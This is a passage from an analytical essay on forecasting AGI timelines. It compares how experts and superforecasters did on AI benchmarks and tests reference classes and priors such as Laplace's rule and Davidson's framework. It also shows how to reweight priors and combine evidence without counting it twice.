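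The groups also trusted different people. For the median sceptic, the most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. Learning that prominent AI alignment researchers had halved their risk estimates would have strongly affected the concerned group's forecasts but left the median sceptic's unchanged.

*Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly attributes most of the conflict to different causal models and forecasts, not different values.

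In the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter suggests that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that kills everyone. Sceptics can point to that historical record, while the concerned group has to explain why the future will be different. Another commenter accepts this but replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thinks an argument that fails to persuade people selected for their accuracy is probably not good enough.

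The historical record places some burden of proof on people who predict something new, but it doesn't establish how much. Every technology was once unprecedented. One sceptic started at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, which would require confidence that no relevant reference class gives a much higher figure. One concerned participant said the variety of classes "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". The second commenter's argument is stronger, but it depends on whether superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitical questions carries over to AI.

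### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The tournament provides a partial test because 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some of these were about AI benchmarks, and AI did better on them than most participants had expected. The next table, from the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, shows the probabilities that the two groups gave in 2022 to scores as high as those AI had reached by mid-2025.

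| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Together, the three results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 17 to 1 if they were independent, but the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should therefore now put between 70% and 95% of their trust in the experts on this kind of question.

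But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's scoring is therefore no reason to prefer one group in general. It is a reason to discount superforecasters' low estimates of AI capabilities, and a much weaker reason to discount their estimates of extinction risk. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions less than two years ahead, so nobody has shown that they can forecast events as far off as 2100.

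### Forecasts made since then

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with the predictions of several groups, including his own as a member of the institute's panel. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

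The largest errors were in mathematics. The forecasts in the first two rows below are from the 2022 tournament, as reported by Rosenberg and colleagues, and the other rows are from Todd.

| Milestone | Who made the forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 13 years | 3 years |
| The same | Experts, 2022 | 8 years | 3 years |
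| Solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 30 years | Under 2 years |
| Score of about 95% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd, August 2025 | About 5 years | About 1 year |

These errors show that forecasters tended to expect progress to be too slow, but not how much earlier AGI will arrive. Shortening the panel's 24-year wait until 2050 in proportion to the 2022 experts' error would reduce it to 9 years, while using the AI researchers' error would reduce it to less than 2. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, since computers can check many of the answers.

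The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show one source of the error. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the trend since 2019 but is much longer than the doubling time since 2024. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters.

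The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach an 8-hour horizon by 2030. The seven-month trend, continued from 1.5 hours, would have reached 8 hours in September 2027, so this forecast implied slower progress than even the older trend.

Todd explains his own misses in a similar way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. AI progress is steady on a scale where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain in score can precede a very large one.

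### Where forecasters did better

Todd's comparison covers a short period and only the forecasts he chose, so it should be checked against other scoring exercises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was somewhat low, at 60% against an actual score of 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was off by 20 percentage points.

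The FrontierMath result contrasts sharply with Todd's. In August 2025 he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts but lower than the score AI reached by the end of 2025. Whether people underestimate AI therefore depends on whom one asks and which trend they extend.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examined an older set of forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Judged on the benchmark questions alone, these forecasters would have seemed too conservative about AI in general.

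Economic forecasts now have a mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to a survey about 2025 also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Most panelists expected AI to assist 4% of work at the end of 2025, but it assisted 5.7%. But most forecasters said that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

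These results are compatible because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so AI companies can easily beat their revenue forecasts with little effect on national statistics. The accurate GDP forecasts are also weak evidence of who will be right later, because most people who expect rapid change expected it to start after 2026. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and still expected most of the economy to continue as normal for a while.

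### Better capability forecasts may not settle the argument

The benchmark record is good evidence against priors that made rapid progress in AI very unlikely. Someone who gave AI's present abilities a 5% chance in 2022 should now give more weight to views that made them likely. But they can still expect slow economic change if they think regulation, physical limits or human choices are the main obstacles.

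A small 2025 pilot study separates the two questions. METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it is that AI progress will become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so learning that AI had this ability would remove most of the disagreement.

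Both groups also forecast extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or even tenfold, so the gap between them remained. The experts generally thought this acceleration would mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it implied AGI, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

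METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, they show why the experts' better record of forecasting MATH and MMLU scores isn't enough reason to replace superforecasters with experts on every question. That record is a reason to trust the experts' forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but no comparable record exists for forecasts of energy use after AGI.

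## Comparing the choices and testing which can be defended

A panel's track record helps in judging its forecasts on the kinds of questions it has already answered. No method has a track record of forecasting AGI, so a forecaster has to compare the methods by their assumptions. The table lists one result for each case and a choice that changes that result a great deal.

| Case | AI compared with | Milestone | Result | Influential choice |
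|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Nothing; it uses only the years without success | AGI | 12% in the ten years after 2026 | First-trial probability: 12% at 1/2, 2.6% at 1/300 |
| Davidson, counting years | Goals of research fields, past transformations, conjectures | AGI | 4% by 2036, from 2020 | First-trial probability: 0.5% at 1/3000, 12% at 1/50 |
| Davidson, counting effort too | The same | AGI | 8% by 2036, from 2020 | First-trial probability, counting researcher-years: 3.3% at 1/1000, 13% at 1/100 |
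| Biological anchors | The brain and evolution | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 | Yearly algorithmic progress: 2051 at 1.3-fold, 2031 at sixfold |
| Long-run growth | Earlier accelerations | 30% growth in world output | Median 2043 in Roodman's model | Length of the record: 2043 using 12,000 years, never using the last 150 |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Faster productivity growth | About one extra percentage point a year | Whether AI helps workers or replaces them: one point, or possibly explosive growth |
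| AI's recent trends | Earlier AI models | Automated coder | June 2029 | Required time horizon: April 2028 for a work-month, September 2031 for 100 work-years |
| Forecasting panel | Whatever each panelist prefers | AGI | Median 2050 | Correcting for past errors: 2035, if experts are as far off as they were about the Mathematical Olympiad |

The milestones differ too much for anyone to average the results. The last column is more useful because it shows what kind of disagreement causes each gap. In the first three rows, the disagreement is mostly about priors. For the anchors, it is about an input that people have since measured, so someone can move Cotra's date from 2051 to 2031 without changing their view of the brain. The dispute over general-purpose technologies is partly about whether the term covers technology that replaces workers as well as technology that helps them.

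Some forecasts depend on both a measured input and an unmeasured assumption. METR measures how fast time horizons double, but nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs, and either can move the forecast date by about three years. Even Davidson's result depends heavily on one input, the growth rate of AI research. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, raising that rate from 3% to 21% a year raises the forecast from 3.2% to 11%, nearly as large an effect as changing the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100. People can at least try to settle the growth rate by counting researchers.

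*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, values Davidson's framework mainly as a check on more detailed models, which may share the same errors. That seems right, since several of those models rely on the same few measurements by Epoch AI and METR. But the review also puts the framework's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century, which doesn't match Davidson's figures. His central probability of AGI by 2100 is only 20%, so his median falls after 2100.

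### The dispute over reference classes

In 2005, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether AI has a usable reference class. Yudkowsky claimed on a mailing list that the outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that AI has no such cases. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that looser comparisons can also be useful. He suggested collecting past forecasts of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered in the same thread that if the reference class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view.

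Hanson's data set would be well worth having. It resembles the list of predictions from 1920 that Davidson wanted to test his framework with but never compiled.

Yudkowsky made the objection at more length in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he called the problem "reference class tennis". One commenter had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with prophecies of a new world, which supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky added a class of his own, containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, to show that he could do the same. He pointed out that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI was similar to their class all along.

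His main argument is that the experiments on the outside view tested forecasts about cases that closely resembled past ones. In one, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished earlier essays. The next essay is a draw "from the same barrel" as the last. Self-improving AI and the invention of agriculture do not come from the same barrel, so the students' essays are no reason to stop considering other arguments about AI. *inside outside view*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example. If one person compares the internet with agriculture and another compares it with television, both can claim the outside view, and neither can settle the disagreement.

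In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the debate. He sees inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, and thinks the important question is how reliable a forecaster's concepts have been. Anyone who reasons from "intelligence" and "self-improvement" should therefore check how well others have predicted things with those concepts. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to the concept of a "growth mode".

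Kokotajlo would drop the phrase "outside view" because people use it loosely. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He likes several of the other methods called by that name, but wants people to say which one they are using.

Defenders of the broader usage reply that most of these methods are still statistical, and that people who abandon them often turn to worse causal stories. Around 2020, for example, some forecasters reasoned that AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing. But Hans Moravec had already compared AI with insects around 1990, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. Although Bostrom may not have meant it very seriously, this small class of earlier judgements is a good reason to doubt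 the newer one, even without a theory of insect minds.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering a single true probability for each event. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but a forecaster still has to choose a model.

*Multitudinous outside views* shows how a good model can make that choice easier. Its example is a 2020 forecast of Tesla's share price, then $1,800. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so past prices were a terrible guide, and other carmakers were worse. It describes doing very well on such questions in forecasting tournaments by using options prices, which reflect how far traders expect a share to move. If prices follow a random walk, the relevant past cases are *movements*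 in price, and it matters much less whose shares they are. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare growth rates in compute and efficiency instead of the dates of past inventions, though forecasters still have to decide how much growth is enough for transformative AI.

Yudkowsky is right that no reference class for AI meets his standard. But his alternative, causal reasoning, leads to "weak, vague predictions", and people who have to plan need dates. They will use imperfect comparisons, so it helps to be able to tell the tolerable ones from the bad ones.

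### Five tests

A forecast shouldn't change when someone describes the same facts in different words. But for the early years of AI research, switching from yearly to monthly trials under Laplace's rule raises the chance of AGI within a decade from 91% to 99%. Davidson avoids this problem by fixing the chance of success over a long period and working backwards to the number of virtual failures. A 25% chance within a century means 300 virtual failures if trials are years and 3,600 if they are months. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next ten is 2.6% with either yearly trials, 10/(300 + 70 + 10), or monthly trials, 120/(3,600 + 840 + 120).

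Reference classes can fail in the same way. A commenter in *Meta question here*, a discussion of why reference classes work at all, finds that even a tiny change to the class can reverse the answer. The example is cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, which looks hopeless when grouped with promises of immortality but reasonable when grouped with technologies for preserving things people want to keep. AGI forecasts based on the time between an idea and its realisation have this weakness, since starting from Babbage instead of the ancient Greeks changes the forecast more than tenfold.

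A sound method should also produce sensible forecasts for other technologies. Suppose ten fields have each spent 70 years pursuing something as momentous as AGI without success. Laplace's rule predicts 1.2 successes in the next ten years, or about one every eight years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the prediction is one every 38 years, which is still frequent but not implausible. In Davidson's everyday example, Laplace's reasoning implies that a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for only about another month.

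Hyperbolic growth also does badly here. Von Foerster's equation predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, and it was wrong. That failure is a reason to distrust the part of a superexponential trend in AI's time horizons where the doubling time approaches zero, though it doesn't refute the trend itself.

The class also has to contain enough cases to provide useful statistics, and those cases have to be similar enough to the new one to be relevant. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, traces the standard advice to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended the narrowest class with adequate statistics. Yudkowsky's barrel metaphor adds that the new case should resemble the old ones about as much as they resemble each other.

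No reference class for AGI is both large and similar to AGI. Mathematical conjectures are numerous but unlike AGI. Farming and industry had effects on the right scale, but they are only two events, too few to estimate a rate with any precision. If such events happen at random, a count of two is compatible with an expected number over the same period of anywhere from 0.36 to 6.3 (a 90% interval). Davidson's upper limit of 1/130 a year for transformative developments could then be anything from about 1/730 to 1/41, even if every other assumption behind it is correct. AI models are numerous and similar to each other, so the models in METR's trend are by far the best class for predicting the next few models. AGI is further away, and may differ from today's models more than they differ from one another.

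Forecasters should also not pick a reference class for the answer it gives. It is hard for others to check whether they have, because a forecaster can choose any first-trial probability from 1/3000 to 1/50, report anything from 0.5% to 12%, and cite a respectable reason each time. Knowing when a choice was made helps somewhat. Hanson fitted his growth modes in 1998, so he can't have chosen them to suit today's AI. A start date of 2012 is more suspect, because people chose it after deep learning had worked. Yudkowsky recommends listing the actual events without their labels and asking how much evidence they provide about the new case. "Two past growth modes" then becomes "people took up farming, and later built factories", which sounds like weaker evidence about software.

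The last test is whether the method has predicted well. Cotra got spending and hardware prices about right and algorithms badly wrong. Roodman's model has predicted too much growth since 1990. AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and most panels expected capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. Trend extrapolation has the best record over a year or two, but that is little evidence of its accuracy over 20 years.

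No method passes all five tests, but the tests together exclude several choices. Laplace's 50% chance in the first year fails the first two, and so does treating each year since 5000 BC as a full trial, because that would make almost any modern invention look nearly impossible. An unlimited hyperbola fails the second and has a poor record. First-trial probabilities between about 1/1000 and 1/100 remain defensible, as does extrapolating AI trends for a few years, but these choices still give different forecasts.

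### Giving weight to several priors

A forecaster who can't choose between several reasonable priors can give each a weight. As with Davidson's units of effort, these weights should shift in response to the lack of AGI so far. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of n failures in a row is

(N − 1)/(N − 1 + n).

Suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. To get the weights for 2020, they multiply each starting weight by the corresponding chance of 64 failures, then rescale so the weights add up to one.

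| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With the new weights, the overall chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. Keeping the weights equal would give 9.5%, and most of the extra probability would come from a prior that the failures have largely discredited. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same method gives 3.3% for the following ten years, compared with 5.9% with equal weights.

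Reweighting the priors to reflect the years without AGI matters less when none of them was very optimistic. When Davidson starts with equal weight on only 1/100 and 1/1000, reweighting lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%. It matters more for some units of effort. When he splits the weight equally between calendar years and an aggressive version of the compute count, 64 years without AGI reduce the weight on compute from 50% to 23%, and the forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%.

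This procedure assumes that one of the priors is correct. That is reasonable for first-trial probabilities, but less so for units of effort, since time, researchers and compute probably all contribute to progress. More evidence would then shift weight to whichever single unit fits best, even if a combination would fit better. Davidson suggests defining a trial as a rise in some combination of labour and compute, but leaves this for future work.

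### If AGI might be impossible

Every prior discussed so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if the effort continues. Someone who doubts this can include "AGI is impossible" as another hypothesis, under which the 64 failures were certain. Giving that hypothesis an initial probability of 20% produces the following results. All rows are Davidson's except the last, which applies the same calculation to Laplace's rule.

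| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | AGI by 2036 with no weight on "impossible" | With 20% at the start | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 1.1% | 94% |

Below the 1/20 row, expecting AGI to be easier lowers the forecast, because someone who thought AGI would take only a year or two, if it was possible at all, would have concluded long ago that it was impossible. Laplace's 20% therefore depends on giving impossibility zero probability, which is odd for a rule meant to express ignorance.

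For someone with a more sensible prior, allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible hardly changes the forecast for the next few decades. It also makes little difference whether they call AGI impossible or give it a first-trial probability of 1/10,000, since 64 failures would be 99% likely under that prior. A 20% chance that AGI is impossible now looks too high anyway. Human brains are general intelligences, and AI that can do a skilled person's day of programming is much more likely in a world where AGI is possible. A forecaster who raises the probability of impossibility because AGI has not arrived should also lower it because of the progress AI has made.

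### When evidence outweighs the starting weights

The same method works for evidence about AI's progress, though nobody can calculate the strength of that evidence as neatly. In an invented example, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 on a slow view and a 60% chance on a fast view. Someone who gives the fast view 20% of the weight and the slow view the rest has an overall forecast of 16%.

Now suppose AI improves very quickly for a year, which was 80% likely on the fast view and 20% likely on the slow one. This evidence favours the fast view by 4 to 1, so the weights become equal and the forecast rises to 32.5%. The next table shows forecasts for people with three different starting weights.

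| Evidence in favour of the fast view | Starting with 5% on it | With 20% | With 50% | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% | 33% | 25 points |
| 4 to 1 | 15% | 33% | 49% | 34 points |
| 16 to 1 | 30% | 49% | 57% | 27 points |
| 100 to 1 | 51% | 58% | 59% | 8 points |
| 1,000 to 1 | 59% | 60% | 60% | 1 point |

Moderate evidence for the fast view makes the two people with the most extreme priors disagree more, because the sceptic needs stronger evidence before giving that view much weight. Their forecasts converge only when the evidence favours the fast view by much more than 19 to 1, the sceptic's initial odds against it. So two reasonable people may disagree more now than in 2023 even if both have taken account of the new evidence.

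Evidence of 100 to 1 is also harder to find than a long list of impressive results suggests. Five benchmark scores that each favour the fast view by 2 to 1 amount to 32 to 1 if they are independent. If one improvement in the underlying models raised all five, together they amount to little more than 2 to 1. For the person who started at 20%, the forecast is 54% if the scores are independent and 23% if they share that one cause.

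### How broad a forecast should be

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that when experts keep disagreeing, most people should spread their probability widely across possible dates. His first reason is that the people who disagree are intelligent and well informed, and come from fields whose evidence no single person can judge. To hold a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of them understand the question better than you do.

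Ord adds that even experts known for predicting early dates have broad distributions. In March 2026, when Ord was writing, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard this explained properly would conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", and that this would be a better summary than "four years". Ord also warns officials not to use the uncertainty to justify believing whichever date they like.

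The reply is that disagreement is only one kind of evidence. One forecaster who answered Ord gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and says that deferring to other experts barely changes this. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* gives a more general reason for a narrower range. It argues that superintelligence is especially likely in decades when AI progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could be near, and unlikely before those signs appear or centuries after them.

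This is plausible, but people have misread similar signs before. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Today's evidence is far better than his, but the argument about special decades would have sounded convincing then too, so most of the support for a narrow range has to come from the measurements.

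A calculation with invented numbers suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose the fast view gives AGI a 50% chance by 2029, 95% by 2035 and 100% by 2040, while the slow view gives 10% by 2035, 15% by 2040 and 50% by 2070. With 80% of the weight on the fast view, the median is about 2030, but AGI doesn't become 90% likely until 2070. Raising the weight to 90% hardly changes the median, but AGI then becomes 90% likely by the late 2030s.

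Good evidence can therefore justify a confident forecast about the next few years well before it justifies ruling out a long wait. This may be why the AI Futures Project's forecasters agree much more closely on their early dates than on their late ones. Ord's case is strongest for the late end of the range, where the forecast depends on the small weight left on slower views. It is weaker for the early end, where forecasters need not respect every expert equally because some groups have predicted AI's capabilities better than others.

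### Counting evidence twice

All of these calculations go wrong if the same evidence affects both the prior and the update. In the two-view example, someone who starts with 20% on the fast view and counts the 4-to-1 evidence twice ends up with a forecast of 49% instead of 32.5%.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice with the cases in the table. For example, they might start counting trials in 2012 because deep learning turned out to work, then raise the forecast again because deep learning is working. Double counting can also lower the forecast. Davidson warns against giving a prior a low starting weight because it predicted AGI too early, since the 64 failures already reduce that weight.

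Using an expert panel as a prior can lead to a subtler form of double-counting. Someone might start from the experts' median of 2050, then move it earlier because time horizons have doubled so quickly since 2024. But the panelists answered in April and May 2026, when METR had already published most of the data behind that trend. Only later results, such as METR's November update, are clearly new. A forecaster can legitimately disagree with the panelists because they seem to have known about the trend and given it too little weight, but that judgement about the panelists needs its own evidence.

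It helps to record the date of the latest evidence behind each prior. Davidson makes this fairly easy by imagining a person isolated since 1956. A panel's median has no such cutoff date, because nobody knows what each panelist had read or how much of it they believed.
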